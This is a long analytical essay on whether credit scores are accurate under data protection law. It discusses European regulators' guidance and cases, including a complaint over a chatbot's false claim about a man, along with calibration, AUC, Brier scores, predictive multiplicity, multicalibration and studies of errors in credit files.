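Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, gives the fullest account of any single authority. Its *Accuracy, suitability and quality of data in processing personal data* describes accuracy as fitness for the purpose of the processing, which may require truth but may also require precision, completeness or freedom from bias. The techniques it discusses include logistic regression, and it gives assessments of a person's financial reliability as an example of an output that must be accurate enough for its purpose.

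The AEPD expects a controller to set a minimum quality for its results and to choose measures that show whether they meet it. The agency says a controller that ignores such measures can neither guarantee nor demonstrate that the processing achieves its purpose. It also warns that good average performance can hide mistakes about individuals, so a system that affects particular people needs further checks. Under this guidance, a bureau could not meet its accountability duty by pointing to correct files and a well-known statistical method.

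The AEPD addresses a problem almost exactly like Anna's. It explains that an error in *non-personal* data, in which it includes some of a system's configuration parameters, can make the result inaccurate under the GDPR even if all the personal data are correct. The deduction of 0.9 for a young account is such a parameter. It is the same for everyone, so it isn't personal data, but it goes into a statement about Anna. On the AEPD's reasoning, a fault in the framework makes the resulting score inaccurate, which answers the objection that the framework cannot itself breach the accuracy principle because it is not personal data.

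The AEPD also accepts some false data if the data are fit for purpose. For example, a developer may replace missing salaries with averages if the dataset remains suitable for training a system, even though the averages are probably wrong for the people concerned. The AEPD applies a stricter standard to results that affect a particular person.

Another AEPD example shows why that restriction matters. In a table of nine people, those from one postcode have an average credit history value of 0.65, while the others average 0.85. The AEPD treats this difference as bias and removes it by adding 0.2 to the value of each person from that postcode. This may be sensible if the lower values reflect past discrimination, but if they reflect missed payments, the adjustment replaces true values with false ones. The table can't show which explanation is right because it doesn't include what happened to later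 loans.

The purpose test also lets a bureau argue that its formula is good enough because lenders make money with it. The AEPD limits this argument by requiring that results respect the rights of the people concerned, but it doesn't explain how much weight to give a wrong refusal. It also sees a danger in demanding too much accuracy, which often requires more data, because data minimisation allows a controller to collect only what it needs. A bureau could not demand everyone's bank statements to improve its predictions slightly.

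Under Spanish law, a controller that has taken all reasonable steps is not responsible for inaccurate data that it received from the data subject, certain intermediaries, another controller under the right to data portability, or a public register. These exceptions apply only to data obtained from elsewhere, so they do not cover a score that the bureau calculated itself.

### What the choice of principle changes

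Fairness and accuracy are Article 5 principles, so the controller has to demonstrate that it complies with both. A British bureau with an unreliable formula cannot defend itself by saying that Anna hasn't proved anything. Fairness reaches further than accuracy in one respect, because an unsound formula may make the scoring as a whole unfair, even for people whose scores are right.

Fairness also depends on who suffers from an error, which an average error rate doesn't show because it treats all mistakes alike. The ICO gives the example of software that filters job applications. If it wrongly passes an unqualified candidate, the employer and the candidate waste time on an interview, but if it wrongly rejects a qualified one, that candidate loses the chance of a job.

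If Anna's score is inaccurate, Article 16 entitles her to a corrected one, and Article 18 lets her restrict its use while the bureau checks it. If the scoring is merely unfair, she can ask the bureau to erase the score as unlawfully processed, which would leave her with no score to show a lender, or she can leave the matter to the authority. But a claim under Article 16 would require her to provide some evidence of the error, while an authority investigating fairness can get the evidence from the bureau.

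A label should not decide between the two. Writing "estimate" next to Anna's 86% stops a landlord from reading it as a fact about her character, but it does not correct the score to 92%. Even the ICO doesn't suggest that a label is enough, since it also requires the system to be accurate enough for its purpose. But its approach lacks a clear duty to recalculate a person's score when the system turns out to be flawed. The ICO asks the controller to record the flaw, but a lender with an automatic cut-off would probably never read that note.

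### Grades from a school's past

In 2020, the Norwegian authority went beyond guidance and found that a statistical method had produced inaccurate data about students. The International Baccalaureate Organization (IBO) had cancelled its final exams because of the pandemic. The IBO is based in Switzerland and offers its school diploma in about 150 countries. It calculated grades from each student's coursework, the teacher's predicted grade, and a third factor called "school context". Cyndecka explains in *A dystopian story about COVID-19, Artificial Intelligence setting grades and the GDPR* that this factor came from the school's past results and was the same for every student at a school in a given subject and level.

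Suppose two students hand in equally good chemistry coursework, and their teachers predict a 6 for both on the diploma's scale of 1 to 7. One attends a school whose earlier students usually matched their predictions. The other attends a school whose earlier students often scored below their predictions, so the model lowers her grade to 5. These numbers are invented. Nobody outside the IBO could do the real calculation, because the IBO did not disclose the weights. According to Privacy International's *International Baccalaureate grade-predicting algorithm reinforces historical inequalities*, the IBO denied that its model was an algorithm and declined to publish it.

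When the International Baccalaureate Organization (IBO) released its results in July 2020, thousands of the more than 170,000 students received grades well below their teachers' predictions, and some lost university places. The Norwegian Ministry of Education and Research asked the IBO how the grading differed from that of a normal year, and Norway's data protection authority, Datatilsynet, asked how the IBO complied with the GDPR. In August, Datatilsynet announced its provisional view that the IBO had processed personal data unfairly and that the year's grades "are inaccurate" (reproduced in Privacy Kit's newsletter *we intend to order them to redo the awarding of grades*, 2020).

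O'Hare and Amparbeng summarise the reasons in *How Norwegian students' privacy rights might protect their futures*. The grades were unfair because they depended partly on other students' performance, which disadvantaged good students at historically weak schools. The method was not transparent enough for something so important. The grades were also not accurate enough, because the school's record might not reflect a student's own ability or how she would have done in the exam.

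Datatilsynet judged the grading method by whether its inputs suited the purpose, much as Hallinan and Zuiderveen Borgesius would judge a diagnosis made by smell. On this reasoning, a grade could be inaccurate even if the coursework marks, the predictions and the school's past results were all correct, because the method combined them badly. As reported, the reasoning did not depend on an error rate, and there could hardly be one, since without exams nobody knew the right grades.

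Datatilsynet intended to order the IBO to redo the grading, and this remedy was as important as the finding because no student would have had to prove her own case. A student who relied on Article 16 alone would have had to show which grade she deserved, which she couldn't do without an exam.

A credit score openly estimates risk from other people's behaviour, whereas a grade is supposed to certify what one student has learned, so the baccalaureate case is not a reason to reject scoring as such. The closest equivalent to the school factor in credit scoring would be a deduction that every resident of a postcode receives. Anna's deductions at least depend on entries in her own file, and to challenge them she would need evidence that the weights are wrong.

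The case is also a weaker precedent than some commentary suggests. Datatilsynet had only given notice of an order, and the IBO had until 21 August to reply, although O'Hare and Amparbeng write that the IBO could no longer use the model for Norwegian students. Mishcon de Reya's *Will ICO have to investigate the International Baccalaureate algorithm?* (2020) reports that the IBO then adjusted the results and promised that nobody's grade would fall. Its lawyers denied any infringement and argued that the ICO was the competent authority, because the relevant operations were in Cardiff. At the end of August it was still unclear whether the adjustment would satisfy Datatilsynet. The notice is therefore good evidence of how an authority reasons about an unsound method, but it is not a final, binding decision.

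### A fraud list and other enforcement

In April 2022 the Dutch data protection authority fined the tax administration €3.7 million over a list of people whom officials suspected of fraud. About 270,000 people were on the list, some of them wrongly, and people on it could be refused a payment plan for a tax debt. Accuracy was one of the grounds for the fine, as the authority found that the list contained incorrect and outdated information. It also found that the list had no legal basis and several other faults.

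The Dutch case shows that an authority can apply Article 5(1)(d) to an inference, such as a suspicion of fraud. But the authority did not have to measure how often the officials' suspicions were right to reach its finding. If an investigation clears a suspect, a list that still presents him as one is out of date, however good the original reasons for suspecting him were. Anna's score contains no such discarded suspicion. The case would help her more if the bureau had learned that its formula was wrong and kept selling the old scores.

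Authorities can deal with many complaints about credit ratings without assessing accuracy. Datatilsynet's annual report, *Årsrapport for 2020*, mentions about 40 complaints about credit ratings that year from individuals and sole traders. Datatilsynet issued four fines, between 75,000 and 150,000 kroner, to businesses that had obtained a rating without a legal basis. The quality of the rating makes no difference to such a fine, because the business should not have had it. A missing legal basis is also much easier to prove than a faulty weight in a scoring model.

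The Irish Data Protection Commission also gives accuracy little prominence in its account of its work on AI, *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026), which covers its advice to technology companies between 2021 and 2025. The chapter of observations on AI has sections on transparency, legal basis, the right to object, data minimisation, children and automated decisions, but none on accuracy. This is only weak evidence that the Commission neglects accuracy, since the subject can come up under other headings. The Commission now has a case in which accuracy will be hard to avoid.

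### False statements by chatbots

Jansen describes in *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals* how ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, falsely stated that a Norwegian man had murdered two of his children and gone to prison for it. The text gave his full name and included details that resembled his real life. In March 2025 the privacy group noyb complained to Datatilsynet, Norway's data protection authority, that OpenAI had breached the accuracy principle. As of October 2026, the complaint was with the Irish Data Protection Commission.

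Engineers call such an output a hallucination. Jansen stresses that the model generates new information rather than repeating a mistake from its training data, because it is built to produce plausible language. He therefore asks whether every hallucination about an identifiable person is personal data, which depends on whether it appears to be fact or fiction. A story in which a user casts a neighbour as a pirate probably isn't a claim about the neighbour. The murder text is a much easier case because it identified a real man and presented a crime as part of his life, and false information about a person is still about that person.

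Hallinan and Zuiderveen Borgesius would call the alleged murder a fiction rather than an inference because no known facts support it, whereas Anna's score is based on entries in her file. Disproving the two statements also requires different evidence. Court records can already show whether the man was convicted, while only the outcomes of many similar borrowers could disprove Anna's 86%.

For the same reason, high statistical accuracy does not excuse the chatbot. Even if 999 of every 1,000 statements it makes about people were true, the statement about the murder would still be false, and the man would be entitled to object to it. The rate among similar people matters for a score because the score is meant to express that rate, but it is irrelevant to whether a particular person has been convicted.

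OpenAI could argue that ChatGPT's output is accurate enough for its purpose because ChatGPT is a tool for generating text, not a register of facts. Fox Rothschild's *The United Kingdom’s Information Commissioner’s Office has issued guidance on the accuracy* (2024) summarises the ICO's position on generative AI, under which developers should assess the risk of hallucinations and tell others about it. Companies that offer an application to the public should make sure that people don't use it for purposes that require more accuracy than it has, for instance by telling them clearly how reliable it is and monitoring what they use it for.

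This is sensible advice for a user who wants help with a short story, but it works less well for someone who types in a man's name to find out who he is. That user cannot tell from a general warning that the chatbot makes mistakes which sentence is wrong. The warning also does not turn the sentence into an estimate, as a label can do for a score, because the text contains no probability and whether the man had been convicted was never uncertain. The British distinction between facts and guesses offers OpenAI little protection here, because even the narrowest form of the accuracy principle covers a false statement of fact.

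The remedies differ as well. A bureau that accepts Anna's complaint can change a weight, recalculate her score and send the new one to the lender. The Norwegian man needs the chatbot to stop producing the accusation. Deleting one conversation would not prevent the next user from reading something similar, because the chatbot generates each answer anew.

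## What it means for a probability about one person to be accurate

No single event can disprove a probability in the way that a court record can disprove a chatbot's story about a conviction. Suppose a bureau gives a borrower a 95% chance of repaying, and he defaults. If the estimate is right for everyone who receives it, one in twenty of them will default, and he may be one of them. If he repays, that doesn't prove the estimate right either, because most people with an 80% chance also repay.

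A single outcome provides a little evidence about whether a forecast was accurate. A default is four times as likely for a borrower with an 80% chance of repaying as for one with a 95% chance. But one outcome can prove a forecast wrong only if the forecast was 0% or 100%.

Some critics of risk scores have tried to put a margin of error on one person's forecast. Hart, Michie and Cooke, whose attempt the statistician Dawid (2014) discusses in *On Individual Risk*, imagined a card game that the player wins 75% of the time. They calculated that the player could be confident of winning between 74% and 76% of 10,000 deals, between 66% and 82% of 100 deals, and between 12% and 99% of a single deal. Dawid replies that a player wins either none or all of a single deal, so the last range doesn't describe any possible result. A borrower who told a court that his score had an individual margin of error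 of 87 points would make the same mistake.

### Calibration

Calibration compares predictions with outcomes for many people at once. Höltgen (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, defines it for any set of cases. Predictions are calibrated if they add up to the number of events that occur:

Σ *p*ᵢ = Σ *y*ᵢ

Here *p*ᵢ is the predicted probability in case *i*, and *y*ᵢ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Of 1,000 borrowers whom a bureau gives a 95% chance of repaying, 950 should repay. *Does calibration mean what they say it means* (Hu, 2024) sets out a stricter and more common definition, which applies to each score separately: among the people with score *r*, the share who have the outcome must also be *r*, or P(*Y* = 1 | *s* = *r*) = *r*.

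Chance alone will cause some mismatch between the predicted and actual repayment rates. If *n* people each have a probability *p* of repaying, the number who do so has a standard deviation of √(*n* × *p* × (1 − *p*)). For 1,000 people at Anna's 86%, that is about 11, so in 95% of cases between 838 and 882 of them will repay. If 920 repay, chance is not a believable explanation, and 86% is the wrong figure for this group. With only 50 people, the range is 38 to 48, so 46 repayments, or 92%, wouldn't show that 86% is wrong. The calculation assumes that people default independently of one another. In a recession they don't, so a careful test would cover several years.

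A forecaster can be calibrated and still know very little. Dawid imagines a place where it rains every second day and a forecaster who always announces a 50% chance of rain. Over a year his forecasts match how often it rains, but on the odd days alone it rains every time. Dawid therefore describes a series of stricter tests, the strictest of which checks the forecasts within groups defined by the information the forecaster was using, such as all Tuesdays that followed two wet days. For a credit bureau whose formula uses the age of a person's oldest account, this test would compare predictions with repayments separately for people with short and long credit histories.

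A lender needs calibrated predictions to forecast its income. Höltgen proves that predictions give the correct total payoff if they are calibrated within every set of cases with the same stakes. A lender that earns €100 on a repaid loan and loses €900 on a failed one will make €50,000 on 1,000 loans with a calibrated 95% probability of repayment. The total is the same whichever 50 borrowers default, so the lender has no financial reason to care which ones do.

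### Separating power and the Brier score

A bureau could achieve overall calibration by giving every applicant the average repayment rate, but no lender would pay for that. Lenders also want separating power, which is usually measured by the AUC, or "area under the curve". Take every possible pair of one borrower who defaulted and one who repaid. The AUC is the share of pairs in which the defaulter had the higher predicted risk, with ties counting as half:

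AUC = (pairs in the right order + ½ × ties) ÷ all pairs

An AUC of 0.5 means the score ranks people no better than a coin toss, and 1 means it ranks them perfectly. Credit analysts often convert AUC to a Gini figure (2 × AUC − 1), which is 0 for a useless score.

The third measure goes back to a meteorologist at the US Weather Bureau, Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*. In its usual modern form, the Brier score is the average squared difference between prediction and outcome, so lower is better:

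Brier score = (1/*n*) × Σ (*p*ᵢ − *y*ᵢ)²

Five invented high-risk borrowers are enough to show all three calculations. The table gives their risk of default, which is 100% minus the probability of repayment.

| Borrower | Predicted risk | Defaulted? | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | Yes | 0.09 |
| B | 50% | No | 0.25 |
| C | 40% | Yes | 0.36 |
| D | 30% | No | 0.09 |
| E | 10% | No | 0.01 |

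The predicted risks add up to 200%, or two defaults, and two people defaulted, so the predictions are calibrated over the whole set. Of the six pairs of a defaulter and a repayer, only C and B are in the wrong order. The AUC is therefore 5/6, or 0.83, and the Gini is 0.67. The squared differences add up to 0.80, so the Brier score is 0.16. If the bureau had given all five people a risk of 40%, the total would still have been two defaults, but the Gini would have been 0 and the Brier score 0.24.

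A formula can do well on one measure and badly on another. If the bureau halved all five risks, their order and the AUC would stay the same, but the bureau would predict one default instead of two. Wilson's *Verification of probability and ensemble forecasts*, a set of teaching slides from Canada's environment ministry, treats accuracy, reliability (the meteorologists' word for calibration) and discrimination as separate topics. A high Gini means that a lender is refusing the right people first, but it is no evidence that Anna's 86% is right.

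### Ten thousand applicants

The percentage of correct decisions is the most familiar measure of accuracy and the most misleading. Suppose 10,000 people apply for a loan and 500 of them would default. The lender uses a score with a cut-off, and refuses 60% of those 500 and 15% of the people who would have repaid.

| | Would repay | Would default | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lender accepts | 8,075 | 200 | 8,275 |
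| Lender refuses | 1,425 | 300 | 1,725 |
| Total | 9,500 | 500 | 10,000 |

The lender is right about the 8,075 good borrowers it accepts and the 300 defaulters it refuses, a total of 8,375 correct decisions (83.75%). If it had ignored the score and accepted everyone, it would have been right 9,500 times (95%). Of the 1,725 people it refused, 1,425 (82.6%) would have repaid.

The score looks useful on the other measures, although on these figures it looks worse than having no score. Applicants the lender refuses have a 17.4% risk of default, seven times the 2.4% risk of those it accepts. The table below compares using the score, treated as giving each applicant one of these two risks, with giving everyone the average risk of 5% and refusing nobody.

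| | Refuse nobody | Use the score |
|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 95% | 83.75% |
| AUC | 0.5 | 0.725 |
| Gini | 0 | 0.45 |
| Brier score | 0.0475 | 0.0443 |

With a single cut-off, the Gini is the share of defaulters the lender refuses minus the share of good borrowers it refuses, here 60% − 15%. The lender would also earn more with the score, €627,500 instead of €500,000, if it earns €100 on each repaid loan and loses €900 on each failed one. The percentage of correct decisions treats both kinds of error as equally bad, and because few people default, a lender can raise it by refusing no one.

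A bureau that advertised "95% accuracy" would therefore have told a regulator almost nothing. A claimant could also prove that 82.6% of refusals were wrong without showing that the scores were inaccurate. If the bureau had told the lender that these applicants had an 82.6% chance of repaying, it would have been exactly right about them, and the wrong refusals would have resulted from the lender's choice of cut-off. Assessing what the ICO calls statistical accuracy thus requires at least the four numbers inside the first table and the probabilities the bureau stated.

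A real lender could not fill in the row for refused applicants, because it never made those loans. A bureau can fill in part of it from loans that some of these applicants get elsewhere, but those who find another lender may be better risks than those who don't.

### One person, several groups

Calibration is a property of groups, and Anna belongs to many, including people with new accounts, people with two recent applications, tenants and residents of her town. Each group has its own repayment rate. Philosophers call the difficulty of choosing between them the reference class problem. John Venn described it in the nineteenth century, and Hans Reichenbach later named it. *The reference class problem is your problem too* (Hájek, 2007) argues that it affects every major interpretation of probability, so a bureau can't escape it by redefining what "86%" means.

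Hu describes an invented algorithm that assigns risk scores. The predicted event happens to 80% of people with a score of 8, and this rate is the same for Black and white people and for 20-year-olds and 35-year-olds. But it happens to 92.5% of the men with that score and only 67.5% of the women. Emily, a 20-year-old white woman, has a score of 8. Her risk is 80% if she is counted among white people or 20-year-olds, 67.5% among women, and 70% among 20-year-old white women. Each figure is correct for its group, but none is obviously the right one for Emily.

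Narrowing the group soon leaves too few people to give a reliable rate, which is a problem for the natural answer of using the narrowest group. If we kept adding details such as Emily's job, street and medical history, the group would eventually contain only Emily, and its rate would be either 0% or 100%. Dawid sees little evidence that the rate would settle on a stable value before that point.

The same thing can happen to Anna with two honest bureaus. Suppose 1,000 people have files like hers and 860 of them repay. A second bureau also receives rent records and finds that 600 have always paid their rent and 400 have not. Of the 600, 564 repay, or 94%, and of the 400, 296 repay, or 74%. Anna has always paid her rent, so she gets 94% from the second bureau and 86% from the first. Both scores are calibrated, but the second bureau's formula separates people better because it uses more information.

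Dawid concludes that a probability about an individual is always relative to the information behind it, and says of "objective" individual risks that "there are no such things". *The Discordance of Individual Risk Estimates and the Reference Class Problem* (Stern, 2010) describes how this happens in medicine, where valid methods can give one patient very different risks. Höltgen applies the point to roulette. The usual odds assume that nobody can predict where the ball will land, but in the 1960s Edward Thorp and Claude Shannon built a device that predicted it more accurately than those odds.

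So Anna cannot prove that the first bureau's 86% is inaccurate just by producing the second bureau's 94%. She also can't demand her "true" probability, since nobody could say what it is. Under the Bayreuth judgment, she can still argue that the bureau assigned her to the wrong group or that it has the wrong repayment rate for the group.

Her rent record supports a different complaint, that the bureau's information is incomplete. Dawid suggests that a statute could list the characteristics a risk assessment must consider, and that an individual could appeal if it left out something relevant, provided she made a good case. The GDPR contains no such list. Article 16 does let Anna have incomplete data completed, taking into account the purpose of the processing, and rent payments are plainly relevant to whether someone pays her debts. But the bureau could reply that it may collect only the data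 it needs, and that 86% is correct given the data it has.

### Equally good formulas that disagree

Two bureaus can also disagree about Anna when they hold the same data. Statisticians call this predictive multiplicity, or the Rashomon effect, a name Leo Breiman took in 2001 from a film whose witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event.

Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2019), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, explain this with 100 people, divided by two yes-or-no characteristics into four groups of 25. Everyone with exactly one of the characteristics has one outcome, and everyone with both or neither has the other. A formula that adds up weights, as Anna's does, can get at most three of the four groups right, and there are four ways to do so. Each of these four formulas is right about 75 people and wrong about a different 25. The formulas can't be ranked by accuracy, yet every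 person would get a wrong result from one and a right result from the other three.

The effect is also large in real data. In records used to predict whether defendants would reoffend, Marx and colleagues found a formula that was only 1% less accurate than the best one but gave a different prediction for over 17% of people, a figure they call the discrepancy. They also measured the ambiguity, which is the share of people whose prediction would change under at least one of the formulas that are nearly as accurate as the best one. It was 44%. Marx and colleagues think these people should be able to contest their predictions.

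Two formulas can give a person different probabilities even when their yes-or-no answers agree. In *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification*, Watson-Daniels, Parkes and Ustun (2022) constructed two formulas, with AUCs of 0.88 and 0.89, that gave the same person risks of 9.3% and 40.0%. Neither formula would satisfy a strict regulator, because both differed from actual outcomes by 16 or 17 percentage points on average. But the researchers also examined seven real datasets from medicine, lending and criminal justice, and in all of them every person's estimate depended to some extent on the choice of formula.

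How serious this is depends on how it is measured. In the breast cancer data, 35.3% of estimates could change by at least 20 percentage points under some formula that performs nearly as well, but no single rival formula would have changed more than 3.6% of them that much. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) similarly finds that the number of good rival models matters less than how much their predictions overlap, and that the problem may be much milder than worst-case figures suggest.

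Ambiguous estimates are more common for some groups than for others. When Watson-Daniels and colleagues predicted rearrest, the estimates were ambiguous by at least 20 percentage points for 98% of Hispanic people, compared with 49% of white and 39% of African American people. Estimates were also more often ambiguous for people with unusual records, so the same may be true for people with short credit files, like Anna.

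Disagreement between formulas is not in itself evidence that a prediction is inaccurate. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) explains that multiplicity means an equally valid model would have given a different prediction, and that the original prediction may still be correct. In its study of medical predictions, some patients' results depended only on the random seed, the arbitrary number that starts a model's training. A patient in that position may reasonably call her result arbitrary, but she needs to know which model is wrong before she can call it inaccurate.

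Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein (2022), in *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts*, show how to find out when the disagreement affects many people. Applied to Anna's case, their method works as follows:

1. Collect everyone to whom formula A gives a clearly lower probability than formula B. Suppose there are 1,000 of them, with an average of 86% under A and 92% under B.
2. Count how many repaid. If it was 920, A is wrong about this group. If it was 860, B is wrong, and if it was 890, both are.
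3. Adjust the faulty formula so that its average for the group is right, which always lowers its squared error.
4. Repeat with the next group on which the two formulas disagree, including people for whom A gives the higher figure, until they agree about nearly everyone.

Each correction reduces a formula's error, which cannot fall below zero, so the process has to end. Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, estimate that two reasonably good formulas would need about 34,000 records, ignoring constant factors, to agree to within five percentage points on 95% of people. A large bureau has far more records than that, so it can rarely excuse widespread disagreement by saying that both formulas are equally good, because the disagreement shows where to look for an improvement.

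The method makes the formulas agree about most people, but agreement does not establish that their estimates are true. Roth and colleagues point out that we could not tell from any weather record whether every day has a 50% chance of rain or God had secretly decided in advance which half of the days would be wet. The formulas will also still differ on a few people. Roth and colleagues call one of them Kasey, and suggest giving him the more favourable estimate or sending his case to a panel of experts, which is practical because there are so few such cases. This is a sensible way to treat him fairly, but it does not make the favourable estimate more accurate.

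Some methods for making models agree do not make them more accurate. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026), for example, proposes corrections that give up some predictive accuracy to reduce disagreement. If a credit bureau told a data protection authority that it had reconciled its formulas, the authority would still have to ask whether the result predicted repayment any better.

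A second formula that scores Anna at 92% is weak evidence on its own. It becomes strong evidence if she can show that the second formula was accurate for the people whom the two formulas score differently. The man whose SCHUFA table contained probabilities between 2.13% and 22.43% for the same bank could ask for this comparison if the spread turned out to come from applying different formulas to the same data.

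It is less clear how often such differences change a person's decision. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026), a study of college admissions, notes that research has mostly ignored whether they still affect the outcome when a person decides. But when a lender applies its cut-off automatically, the choice of formula can decide who gets the loan.

### An error that the average hides

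A formula can pass a calibration test for everyone with the same score and still be wrong about a large, recognisable group of them. For example, the bureau might give 10,000 people a score of 86%, some because their accounts are new and others for different reasons.

| People with a score of 86% | Number | Repaid | Actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young account | 4,000 | 3,680 | 92% |
| Older account | 6,000 | 4,920 | 82% |
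| All | 10,000 | 8,600 | 86% |

The bureau can truthfully tell a court that 86% of people with this score repay. But it has underrated those with young accounts by six percentage points and overrated everyone else by four. People who were overrated have no reason to complain, so the bureau will hear only about the underrating.

The error barely affects overall measures of accuracy. If the bureau gave each group its actual rate, the Brier score for these 10,000 people would fall only from 0.1204 to 0.1180. *Multicalibration Boosting* (2026) uses simulated data to explain that flexible models, such as random forests, often have a lower squared error than a simple linear model but are no less biased within subgroups. *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* (2026) reports the calibration error of the worst subgroup as well, adjusted for its size so that averaging doesn't hide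 a large error in a small group.

In 2018 Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced a remedy called multicalibration, which requires a model to be calibrated within every group on a chosen list. Roth and Tolbert explain that one can achieve this by correcting the model for one group after another, and that each correction reduces the model's overall squared error. A bureau therefore could not argue that fairer figures for young accounts would increase its overall squared error.

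Companies have been slow to adopt the idea. In *MCGrad*, Tax, Haimovich and colleagues (2025), most of whom work at Meta, attribute this to earlier methods, which required engineers to specify the groups by hand, handled very large datasets poorly and sometimes worsened other measures of performance. They propose an algorithm meant to avoid these problems.

Somebody still has to decide in which groups a score must be calibrated. The law can't require calibration in every group because, as Hu shows, only a perfect predictor could achieve it. For any other formula, one can always group together the people it got wrong. *Three Types of Calibration with Properties and their Semantic and Formal Relationships* (2025) adds that the choice of groups is independent of how calibration is defined, so statisticians cannot settle it by refining the definition.

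The characteristics a formula already uses are a good place to start checking a score's accuracy. This is Dawid's strictest test, and a bureau would find it hard to object to. If the bureau lowers people's scores because their accounts are new, it has the data to check whether people with new accounts default more often, and by how much. It may have no data on religion or disability, so errors linked to those characteristics are much harder to find.

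*On the Role of Calibration in Benchmarking Algorithmic Fairness* (2025), a paper on skin cancer detection, notes that influential methods for calibrating within subgroups need large samples to offer any statistical guarantee. Testing many groups also risks false alarms. Someone who tests 100 groups at the usual 5% level should expect about five to look miscalibrated even if the formula is perfectly calibrated for all of them. A claimant who found a group that looked miscalibrated in one year's data would need to confirm the error in another year's.

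This is Anna's best argument that the score is inaccurate. People with young accounts are a large group, the formula distinguishes them from other people, and the gap between 86% and 92% is much too big to be chance among 4,000 people. The gap also matters for the score's purpose, because the first lender's cut-off lies between the two figures. She has to prove only that the bureau's figure is wrong for a group in which its own formula places her, not that her own probability is 92%. The bureau could answer that something else in her file makes her a worse risk than others with young accounts. It would then have to identify that fact and show, from the repayments of other people who share it, that it justifies the lower score.

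## How accurate credit files and credit scores are

Outsiders rarely see the repayment records that could settle Anna's complaint. The most detailed measurements described here are American, and they cover both wrong entries in people's files and predictions that are weak even when every entry is correct.

### Errors in American files

In 2003 the US Congress told the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a consumer protection agency, to find out how accurate credit reports are. The FTC published its main results in February 2013. *FTC Study Reports on Inaccuracies in Consumer Credit Reports*, a summary by the law firm Hunton, describes how 1,001 volunteers reviewed their reports from the three major bureaus with a study associate's help. Participants who found mistakes disputed them with the bureaus. The company FICO rescored the reports with potential errors, and the FTC compared the old and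 new reports to see how much the corrections had changed people's scores.

According to Claims Journal's *Five Percent of Consumers Had Credit Report Errors* (2013), 26% of participants found a mistake in at least one report, and 21% asked for a change and got it. For about 5%, the score changed enough to affect how risky a lender would consider them and what interest rate it would offer.

People have since quoted whichever figure suits them. Associated Press' *1 in 5 consumers had credit report error* (2013) leads with the larger number, while CDIA, the American bureaus' trade association, stresses that the smaller was "just" 5%. Under the GDPR, a person can have a wrong entry corrected whether or not it led a lender to refuse her a loan, so the 21% is closer to the share of people with something to rectify. The 5% is a better measure of harm, though it may be too low, because a small change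 in a score can still matter to someone just below a lender's cut-off.

The 5% is close to the result of an earlier pilot. In the FTC's *Third Interim Report to Congress Under Section 319 of the FACT Act* (2008), 7 of 128 participants (5.5%) had material errors that the dispute process confirmed. With so few people, the true rate could easily have been anywhere from 2% to 11%, and the FTC warned that a national estimate would need a much larger and more representative sample.

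Even the larger study could find only the errors that participants noticed. Someone whose file omits a default has little reason to complain, so the FTC probably missed many mistakes in people's favour. The bureaus also decided which disputes succeeded. A bureau may wrongly reject a complaint, or delete a correct entry because the lender did not defend it, so the 21% could be too low or too high. The figures are nearly 14 years old, and European bureaus collect different data under different rules.

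The German evidence consists of individual complaints. *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), a report by the federation of German consumer organisations (vzbv), draws on cases that local advice centres recorded between March and May 2026. One man asked SCHUFA to correct its record of how long he had lived at his address. SCHUFA would do so only if he bought an official certificate of registration, and did not tell him where it had got the wrong date. Another man asked for information and a correction in early April and had received no reply by the beginning of May. The advice centres select striking cases, and vzbv warns against inferring from them how common such problems are.

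Many errors may never lead to a complaint. *SCHUFA-Score* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a survey in which most Germans had never looked up their score. The FTC avoided this problem by going through people's reports with them, which is why its study remains useful despite its age.

### Noisier scores for people with short files

A credit file with no errors can still be a poor basis for a prediction. Blattner and Nelson (2021) measured this in *How Costly is Noise?* by testing how well VantageScore 3.0, a widely used American credit score, predicted default among mortgage applicants. They used TransUnion's records on 50 million anonymised Americans from 2009 to 2017, which they linked to property records and marketing data.

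Refused applicants had no mortgage to repay, so Blattner and Nelson looked at their other debts. They counted a default if an applicant fell at least 90 days behind on a credit card, car loan or home equity loan within two years of applying. More than 90% of applicants had at least one loan or card on file. Among accepted applicants, default on these other debts was closely related to default on the mortgage, which suggests that this measure is a reasonable substitute.

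The score separated good risks from bad ones less well for disadvantaged applicants. Its AUC was 9% lower for the quarter of applicants with the lowest incomes than for everyone else, and 7% lower for ethnic minorities than for other applicants. These percentages understate the difference in the score's ability to rank people. If the AUC for better-off applicants were a hypothetical 0.80, a 9% drop would make it 0.73, and the Gini would fall from 0.60 to 0.46, a loss of almost a quarter of that ability.

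Blattner and Nelson considered two explanations. The formula might fit the majority well but other people badly, in which case better statistics would help. Alternatively, disadvantaged people's files might contain less information for predicting their future conduct.

To find out, they built their own models from the records of 364,979 applicants. One was a logistic regression with 35 hand-picked variables, and the others were machine learning models that combined many decision trees and could use 219 variables. The models performed about as well as the commercial score and were also less accurate for low-income and minority applicants. Training a separate model for each group or giving the smaller group more weight made virtually no difference to the gap in accuracy.

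Differences in the contents of the files explained much more of the gap, roughly half. Disadvantaged applicants more often had few loans, only a few years of history, only one type of loan or a past default. The rest of the gap was mostly among people with no default on file. Blattner and Nelson suggest that some lenders may not report missed payments, and that some people's defaults may be harder to predict, for instance because their incomes are less stable.

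So the bureau can correct its deduction for young accounts, but it can't supply the history missing from Anna's file. Suppose it raises everyone with a young account from 86% to 92%. Its average for the group is then right, but it still can't identify the 8% who will default as well as it can identify defaulters among people with long files. More data might help, but a better formula applied to the same short files would probably help much less.

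American researchers had already found that groups with the same score default at different rates. Blattner and Nelson also used simulations to show that noise alone can produce this pattern if the groups' underlying risks differ. So even if Anna proved that her group repays at 92%, that would not prove that anyone chose the weights carelessly. The bureau should correct the figure either way, since it knows how old each account is and can adjust for it. An American bureau cannot make such an adjustment for ethnic minorities, because the law forbids it to use ethnicity in a score.

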